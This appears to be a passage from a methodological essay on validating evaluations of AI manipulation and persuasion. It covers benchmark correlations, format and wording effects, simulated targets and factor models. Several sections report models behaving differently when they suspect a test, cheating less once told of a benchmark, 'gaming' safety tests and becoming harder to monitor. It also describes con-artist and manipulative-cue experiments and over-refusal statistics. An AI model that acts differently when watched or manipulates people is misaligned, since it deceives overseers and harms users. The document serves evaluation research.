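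Benchmark authors mostly pick one format for the concept they care about, so this design isn't fully crossed. Few if any benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a standard, so Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of models. Convergence is the average correlation among pairs with the same label, and discrimination is how far that average exceeds the average for pairs with different labels. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole model families.

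Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly. The average same-label correlation was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capability concepts, and many correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias were near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but (leaving out summarization) they agreed just as well across labels as within them, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores ranked models in much the same way.

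Some of the disagreement comes from broad labels. "Unsafe behaviour" covers a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, one of sycophancy and one of attitudes linked to advanced AI risks. There is no obvious reason why a model that knows little about pathogens should also flatter its users less. Desai and colleagues accept this and don't treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

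Refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) have an average correlation of −0.42 when high scores are good on both, but this doesn't establish discriminant validity. A single tendency to refuse could produce the same result, because a model that refuses nearly everything does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. A single tendency towards caution could likewise produce a negative correlation between deception and, say, excessive disclaimers.

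None of the 56 benchmarks measures manipulation or deception. The closest are the sycophancy test, which is multiple-choice, and TruthfulQA, which is labeled "knowledge" and tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers also left out multi-turn tasks, which excludes most persuasion and negotiation tests. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about safety labels in general, but manipulation scores could turn out better or worse.

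### Shared concept against shared format

If format matters, two benchmarks that share a format should rank models more alike than their concepts would lead us to expect. Desai and colleagues tested this with a partial Mantel test on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The test is a regression in which each pair of benchmarks is one observation:

$$r_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}}\,C_{ij} + \beta_{\text{format}}\,F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

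Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a concept, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if they share a format. Ordinary p-values would be wrong because each benchmark appears in many pairs, so a Mantel test shuffles the benchmarks many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a coefficient as large as the observed one.

The researchers coded format in two ways.

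| Coding of format | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with a language-model grader | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| Language-model grader or not | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

They conclude that whether two benchmarks share a language-model grader predicts similar rankings better than whether they share a concept. This is true of these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that format causes the similarity. The published list includes 20 benchmarks for this test, which form 190 pairs. Under the second coding, the pairs divide as follows.

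| Scoring | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model grades both | 36 | 0 |
| Language model grades neither | 29 | 26 |
| Language model grades one of them | 9 | 90 |

All nine benchmarks with a language-model grader are refusal benchmarks. Their 36 pairs share both a concept and a format, so the regression can't separate the effects of concept and format on their agreement. All nine pairs that share a concept but not a format include the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench.

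The reasoning benchmarks probably explain much of the drop in the concept coefficient from 0.138 to −0.058. Four of them are multiple-choice and four take free-text answers, which makes 16 mixed pairs. Under the three-way coding, these pairs share a concept but not a format, so their agreement raises the concept coefficient. Under the two-way coding, they also share a format, so the format coefficient can absorb the agreement.

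The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench gives some evidence of a format effect, though it is only one benchmark. It is labeled a refusal test, but its ranking of models resembles those from other multiple-choice tests more than those from free-text refusal tests. It correlates at about 0.5 with a set of law school admission questions. Choosing between two options may also require something different from turning down a harmful request, so the format may have changed the construct being measured.

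The answer formats also differ in several ways. The multiple-choice tests included an instruction to reply only with an option and a limit of five tokens (word fragments), while the refusal tests with a language-model grader had no such instruction and a limit of 200 tokens. Desai and colleagues re-scored four benchmarks with a different grader, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. A quirk of one grader is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the instruction, the length limit and the habits that language-model graders share all remain possible explanations.

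Their comparison of bias scores is more convincing because it varies both the concept and the method. Several benchmarks give separate scores for gender bias and racial bias. If those labels are right, one benchmark's gender score should agree best with another benchmark's gender score. Instead, the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. The scores therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's comparison between a shared dimension and a shared method by a very large margin. The gap was 0.66 among models released before October 2024 and 0.78 among later ones.

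### Testing a benchmark's label

A group of benchmarks can also contain one that belongs elsewhere. Desai and colleagues' relabelling test compares a benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks for some other concept and its average correlation with the rest of its own group:

$$D = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{other concept}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{own concept}}$$

The test ignores the sign of each correlation. If $D$ is clearly positive, the benchmark behaves more like a test of the other concept.

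The main example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score fitted better with reasoning than with bias ($D$ = 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

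A positive $D$ doesn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning, and the content of BBQ's questions is stronger evidence that it does. The bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any of them would have a low average correlation with its own group. BBQ is also multiple-choice, like half of the reasoning benchmarks, and the test doesn't adjust for format.

The researchers also applied the test to DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict people's incomes, and found that it fitted better with knowledge than with bias ($D$ = 0.14). But they chose that comparison after seeing high correlations in the same data, so the p-value of 0.002 is too low. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted better with its labelled concept than with any of the three capability concepts they tried ($D$ between −0.62 and −0.52).

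A deception benchmark could have the same fault as BBQ. If a seller model misreads a product sheet and overstates the battery life, a rule that checks answers against the facts will record a false claim. An evaluator could correlate the deception score with reasoning benchmarks and with other deception benchmarks. If the score correlates more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks, it probably includes many honest mistakes.

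Desai and colleagues point out that their comparisons don't adjust for general ability, which could raise correlations between unrelated benchmarks. They suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing them. For manipulation scores, that component could include a real general tendency to manipulate, which this step would also remove.

### Rewording the instructions

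Two prompts in the same format can still ask for the same thing in different words. Zaman and colleagues used one wording for each level of framing in their main study, then tested whether the wording mattered in two of the six environments, Bargaining and Sales. For each level, they wrote a formal and a conversational version alongside the original. They checked that the new versions didn't mention rewards or penalties, which would have changed the incentive as well as the wording.

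They then measured how strongly framing affected manipulation under each set of wordings. The table gives the average slope, meaning how much the score changes across the five levels.

| Environment | Main study | Three sets of wordings | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.112 | 0.095, 0.092, 0.078 | 0.088 |
| Sales | 0.026 | 0.034, 0.031, 0.029 | 0.031 |

Zaman and colleagues report that the averages are within 20% of the main study. The published figures put Sales 19% higher and Bargaining 21% lower, which is slightly outside that range. Single sets of wordings differ from the main study by up to about 30%. The three sets agree well with each other, with the largest slope about 1.2 times the smallest in each environment. The researchers had set a limit of four times in advance, which was very easy to meet.

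The check supports only the conclusion that the effect of framing in these two environments doesn't depend on one particular wording. It used a single level of incentive and difficulty in each environment, and it reworded only the framing, not the description of the task, the incentives or the buyer's questions. The other four environments still use only one wording per level.

Inbox Triage shows why that could matter. Its permission reads "You may downweight, archive, or hide" messages on the target topic, but the next sentence reminds the model that the manager's needs determine which messages matter. GPT-5.5 buried messages slightly more under the selfish framing (0.057) than under this permission (−0.005). Zaman and colleagues interpret this as the model following a mild suggestion but declining an explicit licence. Alternatively, it may have taken the reminder as an instruction to be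 helpful. The permission in Bargaining has no such reminder, so the two environments differ in wording as well as in task.

The answer format also differs between environments. Models submit a number through a software tool in Bargaining and Committee, and write free text in Sales and Debate. If a model repeatedly fails to use a tool correctly, the software takes the first valid action on its behalf, and that action can count towards the model's score. A low correlation between Bargaining and Sales could therefore come from differences in task, wording or answer format, and the design can't separate these causes.

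### Awareness of being tested

A prompt can also reveal that the situation is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) observe in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often write that they recognise an evaluation and speculate about what it tests.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), describes a measure Anthropic uses that allows for this. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model rates whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. By this measure, awareness shaped such a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema rightly objects that this frequency doesn't show the direction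 or size of the effect.

For a validity check, the main concern is that awareness of being tested may affect some models more than others. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models doubled, from 23 percentage points to 46. The result is tentative because it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and cheating on a task isn't the same as manipulating a person.

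Models don't always behave better when they know they are being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

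This may explain why the extra line affected Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned a test and hinted at what the test measured. In a sales evaluation, a model would probably disclose the product's defects if the prompt suggests the test is about honesty, but might hide them if it suggests the test is about selling.

When models suspect they are being tested, results from different environments can appear to agree when they don't, or to disagree when the models differ in a stable way. Suppose for simplicity that a model never deceives when it suspects a test. Its measured deception rate is then the rate at which it deceives when it suspects nothing, multiplied by the share of runs in which it suspects nothing. The numbers below are invented.

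| Model | Deception when unsuspecting | Suspicion in sales | Measured in sales | Suspicion in email task | Measured in email task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 36% | 10% | 36% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 24% | 40% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 12% | 70% | 12% |
| D | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| E | 40% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 16% |
| F | 60% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 12% |

Models A, B and C are equally deceptive when they don't suspect a test, but they rank in the same order in both environments because some suspect a test more than others, and those differences are the same in both. An evaluator would report perfect convergence on a tendency that doesn't vary between the models. Models D, E and F do differ in how deceptive they are, and the sales task ranks them correctly. The email task reverses the order because the more deceptive models are also quicker to recognise it as a test.

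Test awareness can also make different dimensions of manipulation look alike. A model that picks up signs that it is being tested may avoid lies, guilt trips and omissions together, which raises the correlations among the three scores. Adding graders doesn't help, because they all score the same altered behaviour. In a matrix with several graders, this effect would look like a general tendency to manipulate.

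Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether models were aware of being tested, and they list this as a limitation. They don't tell models that anyone will score the transcripts, but some of their incentives hint at this. In Debate, Village Commons and Sales, the prompt without an incentive states that performance "is not tracked", while the strongest incentive names a performance metric. These sentences change the reward and may also change whether the model suspects a test. Companies' models may differ in how they react to such hints, and these differences can change quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

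Dropping transcripts in which a model mentions a test is a poor solution. A model can treat a scenario as a test without writing that down, and the remaining transcripts may come from unusually realistic scenarios or from models that explain their reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports signs that AI systems are losing some of the properties that make them possible to monitor, so written reasoning may become a less reliable guide.

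### Crossing wordings with formats

An evaluator can test for wording and format effects together with a small crossed study.

1. Write each scenario in at least two answer formats, such as an open conversation and a choice of actions, with the same facts and the same opportunity to manipulate. Every dimension needs to appear in every format.
2. Write at least three wordings of the instructions for each scenario, preferably by different people. Reword the whole prompt and not just the framing. Have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study check that no version adds a reward, a permission or a hint about a test.
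3. Run every model on every combination, with repeats to estimate random error. Keep the length limit the same across formats where possible, and have the same grader score a sample from each format. Otherwise a difference between formats may really come from the length limit or the grader.
4. Count the answers that the scoring program can't read, separately for each model and format. Record refusals as their own category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 weapons-related questions in Desai and colleagues' study, and the scoring counted those refusals as wrong answers, as if the model lacked the knowledge.
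5. Check that each dimension correlates more highly with itself across formats than with the other dimensions in the same format.
6. Estimate the model-by-wording variance in the same way as the model-by-grader variance. If it is 6 and the variance between models is 20, a single wording limits the reliability of the ranking to 0.77, and averaging over three wordings raises the limit to 0.91.
7. On a subset, add one version that announces a test, one that also names the correct objective and one that names a wrong objective. Compare the changes model by model, since an average over all models can hide a large effect on one of them. If real conversations are available, compare the models' behaviour there as well.

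Before running a partial Mantel test on existing benchmarks, the evaluator should count how many pairs of benchmarks share a concept, a format, both, or neither. If one of these four groups is empty or depends on a single benchmark, the coefficients can't separate the effect of concept from that of format, however small the p-values are.

Averaging scores across paraphrases of a prompt is sensible, because paraphrases are supposed to mean the same thing. Averaging across answer formats needs more care, because Contreras found that two question formats aimed at the same behaviours gave unrelated scores, and an average of unrelated scores has no clear meaning. If a model's deception score in conversations doesn't agree with its score on multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should report the two scores separately and base claims about conversations on the conversation score.

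## Checking scored behaviour against effects on people

An evaluator who wants to treat a propensity score as a warning of harm has to compare it with the model's effects on people, because a model can appeal to guilt in every reply without changing anyone's mind, or change many minds with honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues made this comparison with Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. When they prompted the model to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies, but people's opinions on public policy changed only slightly more often.

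### Two prompts against a set of cards

In each of the three domains, about a third of the participants read static cards. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden prompt specifying the position to promote. Under explicit steering, the prompt also instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the prompt omitted that instruction and told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

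In the policy task, participants considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious civic group. In the finance task, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two fictitious supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial.

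The definition of belief change depended on where a person started on a 100-point scale. People who began on the opposite side from the model "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. People who began neutral or on the model's side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. Bold marks the three outcomes on which the two kinds of steering differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

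| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | **49%** |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
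| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | **59%** |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | **55%** |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

### More cues, similar outcomes

A language-model grader found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the policy replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. This is fairly strong evidence that more cues don't make replies much more persuasive, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

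However, they scored cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much the cue rates differed in finance and health, where three of the eight outcomes did differ. The prompts also varied in more than the cues, since only one told the model not to deceive.

Explicit steering still quite likely has a small effect. Its unrounded percentage is the higher one in all 12 rows. For flipped beliefs about policy, the gap is about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 10. By comparison, conversations under non-explicit steering produced 14 percentage points more flips than the cards did.

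The cards affect the efficacy scores. Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an outcome after a conversation by the odds after reading the cards. Under explicit steering, the ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health, but the percentage of people who strengthened their beliefs after a conversation was lowest in finance, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. The ratio makes finance look by far the most vulnerable domain largely because so few people strengthened their beliefs after reading the finance cards.

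The cards were one-sided too, and every group saw some material. The ratios therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and they depend on how persuasive the reading was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, so dull conversations may partly explain its weak results there.

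Efficacy can be measured through belief or behaviour, and the two measures agree only partly. Explicit steering significantly outperformed the cards on five of the six belief outcomes but on only two of the six behavioural ones. Some of the behaviours are also ambiguous. Someone who asks to see a financial adviser may be acting on the model's advice, or may want a second opinion because they distrust it.

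### Cues that went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how individual cues correlated with outcomes across the policy conversations. In the current version of the paper, which corrects a data-filtering error, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour. Blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people or institutions around the participant correlated with more belief change.

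The paper presents these correlations as exploratory and doesn't correct them for multiple tests. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be up to 32 correlations, and one or two of those should reach significance by chance.

A bigger problem is that the model controlled when each cue appeared, and it may have pressed harder on people who resisted. The next table shows invented results in which a guilt appeal makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to change their mind, but the model uses it mostly on resistant people.

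| Participants | Changed their mind after a guilt appeal | Changed their mind without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 receptive | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| 100 resistant | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All 200 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Overall, the appeal seems to lower persuasion by 20 points, although it raises it in both groups. The positive correlations could mislead in a similar way, because some policies may make it easier to blame an out-group and also be ones on which people hold weaker opinions.

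### How well the grader recognised cues

The grader did well on clear cases. Its accuracy was 0.948 against labels from two to five outside professors. Its precision (the share of flagged replies that contained the cue) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of real cues it flagged) was 0.938.

The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply. The grader's accuracy against their labels fell to 0.573 and its precision to 0.699.

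Experts then labelled a few of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.15 between the experts and the grader, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the grader identifies the cues more consistently than lay people do. They may be right, but 0.15 is barely better than chance and comes from a small sample.

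These errors probably don't explain the difference between 30.3% and 8.8%, because they would shrink it if the grader made the same mistakes under both prompts. The 8.8% figure is less reliable than the difference, since it may include many borderline replies. Noise in the labels also weakens the correlations between single cues and outcomes. Evaluators who want a trustworthy rate need expert labels on a random sample of replies.

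### What a low correlation means here

Propensity and efficacy are different constructs, so a low correlation between them is evidence of discriminant validity and doesn't count against either measure. The alpha of 0.15 is more worrying because it measures agreement about propensity itself.

The discriminant evidence is weak, though. A grader counts the cues, while people report their own opinions, so the two scores measure different constructs by different methods, and a low correlation is unsurprising. Each measure first needs convergent evidence of its own.

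*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) shows how an evaluator can collect such evidence for propensity alone. The evaluation scores whether a model tries to persuade someone on a harmful topic, whether or not it succeeds. Excluding outright refusals, which were considered too easy, its grader agreed with three researchers on 84% of the messages they labelled (a kappa of 0.66).

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, so their results can't show whether models that use more cues are also more persuasive. Even a strong positive correlation between cue use and persuasiveness across models wouldn't show that extra cues persuade people, because training a model to win arguments may make it both better at arguing and more likely to use cues.

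### Detected manipulation and the size of belief shifts

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared several manipulation detectors with changes in people's beliefs. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK, who asked everyday questions such as whether to start investing.

In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive that was either harmful (such as encouraging unnecessary spending) or prosocial (such as pointing out cheaper options). The researchers also varied whether the model could use the participant's profile. Before and after five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement, such as that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices, from 0 to 100.

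Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade every conversation using prompts from four earlier frameworks, and correlated the grades with the size of the belief shift. The correlation was −0.022 for a detector of mental manipulation, 0.039 for a detector of manipulation in courtrooms, and 0.004 for a rating of truthfulness. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness had a significant correlation, at 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. With 1,035 conversations, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero extends only about 0.06 in each direction, which rules out even a moderate relationship between the other three scores and belief shift.

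These results don't rule out a relationship between manipulation and belief change, because the detectors may have missed the manipulation. One detector comes from research on film dialogue, which is very different from investment advice. An evaluator could check whether the detectors score conversations with a harmful hidden incentive higher than those with no incentive. If they don't, their correlation with belief change is uninformative.

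The outcome measure also has problems. Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of each shift, so a person who moved away from the model's advice counts the same as one who moved equally far toward it. A single rating on a 100-point scale is also noisy, because people may give a different number the second time for no particular reason. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but the average was only 3.3 and the median was near zero.

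Language models did better when asked to predict a person's final rating from the conversation. Four models' predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. These correlations are much higher than the detectors', but the tasks differed. The predictors had to get the direction right as well as the size, and they also saw the initial rating. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up, so the initial rating alone may account for part of the correlation. According to the abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people move, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B predicted average shifts of 5.5 and 6.1 points, well above the true 3.3.

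Both studies suggest that counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects on people. Shen and colleagues cite another experiment in which models given only a hidden objective moved people towards harmful options nearly as effectively as models also given explicit psychological strategies.

### Success against another model

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so many evaluators use a second language model as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes MakeMePay, in which the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target. The target has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each tested model.

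GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57% of conversations. But deep research, an OpenAI model built for long research tasks, collected the most money, at 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 had learned to request as little as two or three dollars. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts payments or dollars.

The other persuasion test in the document, MakeMeSay, gives a different ranking again. The tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without realising it. GPT-4.5 succeeded in 72% of games and deep research in 24%, a lower rate than GPT-4o's.

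OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium persuasion risk, citing its performance on these tests. It also said it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a short game leaves out. The target in the game is a language model, so it has nothing at stake when it gives away $30.

The result depends on how the evaluator sets up the mark. The version of *Make Me Pay* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, offers three sets of instructions for the mark. The default instructions describe someone cautious but not overly suspicious. The "guarded" instructions warn that the other party will try to deceive the mark and forbid giving money for any reason, while the "generous" instructions describe someone who wants to give the money away as soon as possible. A donation rate therefore has little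 meaning unless the evaluator states which mark the con artist faced.

### Scores that mix willingness with ability

A model that refuses to play the con artist in MakeMePay earns nothing, so a low score can mean that the model is unpersuasive or that it is well behaved. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) show how much this matters. They adapted nine automated persuasion tests, including MakeMePay, to a shared set-up and ran them on the same 15 models.

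Eight of the tests gave reliable rankings, and the average rank correlation between them was only 0.25. MakeMePay correlated at 0.18 with the average ranking from the other tests and at −0.04 with general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every MakeMePay episode, and each refusal counted as zero dollars. Claude was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, so its poor result on MakeMePay, where the model plays a con artist, is hardly evidence that it can't persuade.

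Some refusals are harder to spot. In a test called False Claim, models had to write a paragraph supporting a falsehood. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The score is roughly a product:

$$\text{score} \approx \text{share of attempts} \times \text{success when attempting}$$

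If corrections never mislead the target, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 0.33 (0.36 × 0.91). A model that always tries to mislead the target but succeeds only a third of the time would get the same score. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the falsehood, False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

An evaluator should report both factors. Their product describes the model as released, but if someone removed its safeguards, the second factor would matter most. That factor is measured only on tasks the model accepts, so it has the same selection problem as Liu and colleagues' strategy scores.

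### Simulated targets compared with people

Even a clean measure of success against a language model is useful only if that model responds somewhat like people do. Studies comparing the two have found several kinds of error. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested efforts to promote environmentally friendly behaviour and warns that interventions that work well on simulated people may work less well on real people, because the simulations lack people's resistance.

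Simulated participants can be very wrong about the size of an effect. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated with real participants in 15 social science studies. Four general-purpose models got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time, but the three frontier models among them misjudged its size by an average of 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations, while a smaller model was off by 0.8. In one study, the frontier models' simulated participants all gave the same answer within each condition, and effect sizes measured in standard deviations become extremely large when answers vary that little.

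If the simulation exaggerated every model's effect equally, an evaluator could still use it to rank models. A simulated target that responds to the wrong tactics is a more serious problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online discussions in which the original posters had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Language models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than those posters did. An evaluation that used a simulated target with this bias would underrate a model that plays on guilt and overrate one that invents expert endorsements. Running more conversations wouldn't remove the bias, just as it wouldn't correct a grader that favours one model's style.

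The simulations also predict individuals' responses poorly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six language models with 391 participants who had read comments from their peers. The models failed to predict which comments people found convincing, and they could predict people's final opinions only when they were given the initial ones.

Better simulations may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gave a simulated person an explicit set of beliefs that each message updates. This simulated person scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary prompted models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) mentions one study that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, and another that found simulated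 users too cooperative. This evidence doesn't justify dismissing every simulation, but evaluators have to validate the one they use.

Replacing one target language model with another isn't enough to show that the scores reflect effects on people. When Dementaviciute and colleagues changed the target from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 in two of their tests, the new rankings of the persuaders correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that the rankings don't depend heavily on which of the two models is the target, but both models could be more easily swayed by credentials than people are.

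A simulated target can affect propensity scores too. In Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic policy conversations, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real participants. They attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated people interact. The prompts may also have contributed, since the researchers could use more aggressive ones without real participants. Explicit steering still produced more cues than non-explicit steering, but comparing the non-explicit rate with a threshold could lead to a different conclusion at 22.3% than at the 8.8% found with real participants.

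### Linking attempts to effects

To find out whether a cue changes minds, an evaluator has to randomize who receives it. The model could write two versions of each reply that make the same argument, and add a guilt appeal to only one. If about half of the participants would change their minds anyway, detecting a 5-percentage-point effect with 80% power takes roughly 1,600 people per version. Akbulut and colleagues had a little over 500 per prompt for flipped beliefs about policy, so they would probably have missed an effect of that size.

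Correlating propensity with efficacy across models costs more. Suppose that models' true rates of changing minds have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, around an average of 50%. For a reliability of 0.80, the error variance has to be a quarter of the variance between models, so each model needs this many participants:

$$n = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2/4} = 400$$

Testing twenty models would require 8,000 people, and the correlation would still have to reach 0.44 to be statistically significant. Few evaluators could afford a study of this size for every model release.

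A cheaper plan is to calibrate a simulated target on single messages. The evaluator collects messages from many models using a wide range of tactics, shows each one to people and to the simulated target, and compares the average belief changes. The comparison should include the correlation and average error within each tactic, since a target that responds too weakly to guilt could still match people well overall. Calibration on single messages doesn't guarantee accuracy over a long conversation, so a few models should also talk to real participants.

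Until an evaluator has done this, success against a simulated target supports a claim only about that target. A propensity score is still useful to anyone who objects to the attempt itself. For example, a company may not want its model to try to frighten customers, even if the customers ignore it.

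## Fitting factor models and testing measurement invariance

A confirmatory factor model estimates in one calculation how much of each score comes from its dimension and how much from its method. The same kind of model can test measurement invariance, the condition that a score relates to its construct in the same way across groups or methods. If a measure of persuasion works differently in India and the UK, for example, a gap between the two countries' scores may not reflect any difference in how persuadable people are.

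### Dimensions and methods in one model

In a confirmatory model with method factors, the score for dimension $d$ by method $m$ is:

$$X_{dm} = \alpha_{dm} + \lambda_{dm} T_d + \gamma_{dm} M_m + \varepsilon_{dm}$$

$T_d$ is the case's level on the dimension, and $M_m$ is the method's effect on that case, such as a grader's dislike of one model's style. The loadings $\lambda_{dm}$ and $\gamma_{dm}$ are how strongly $T_d$ and $M_m$ influence the score. The intercept $\alpha_{dm}$ is the expected score when $T_d$ and $M_m$ are both zero, and $\varepsilon_{dm}$ is error.

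If three graders serve as the methods and each scores three dimensions, there are nine scores, with 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 in total. The model estimates 9 dimension loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations among dimensions and 3 among methods, which makes 33 parameters. (The nine intercepts reproduce the nine average scores, so they don't affect the count.) That leaves 12 degrees of freedom for testing the model. With only two graders, there are 21 variances and covariances for 22 parameters, so the model can't be estimated without further assumptions.

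This version is closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea because it treats dimensions and methods alike. But Marsh and colleagues point out that it often fails even on simulated data built to fit it. The estimation may not converge, or it may produce an impossible result, such as a negative error variance.

The invented grader scores show one reason. Suppose we add another grader, making three, and the correlations keep the same pattern: 0.70 for different dimensions with the same grader, 0.45 for the same dimension with different graders, and 0.35 when both the dimension and the grader differ. If the loadings are equal, each of these solutions reproduces the correlation matrix exactly.

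| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the dimension | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Variance from the grader | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Error | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between dimensions | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correlation between graders' biases | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

There are infinitely many other solutions in between. Unequal loadings can in principle identify a single solution, but when the loadings are nearly equal, a little sampling noise changes the estimates a lot.

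Researchers therefore often use a more restricted version.

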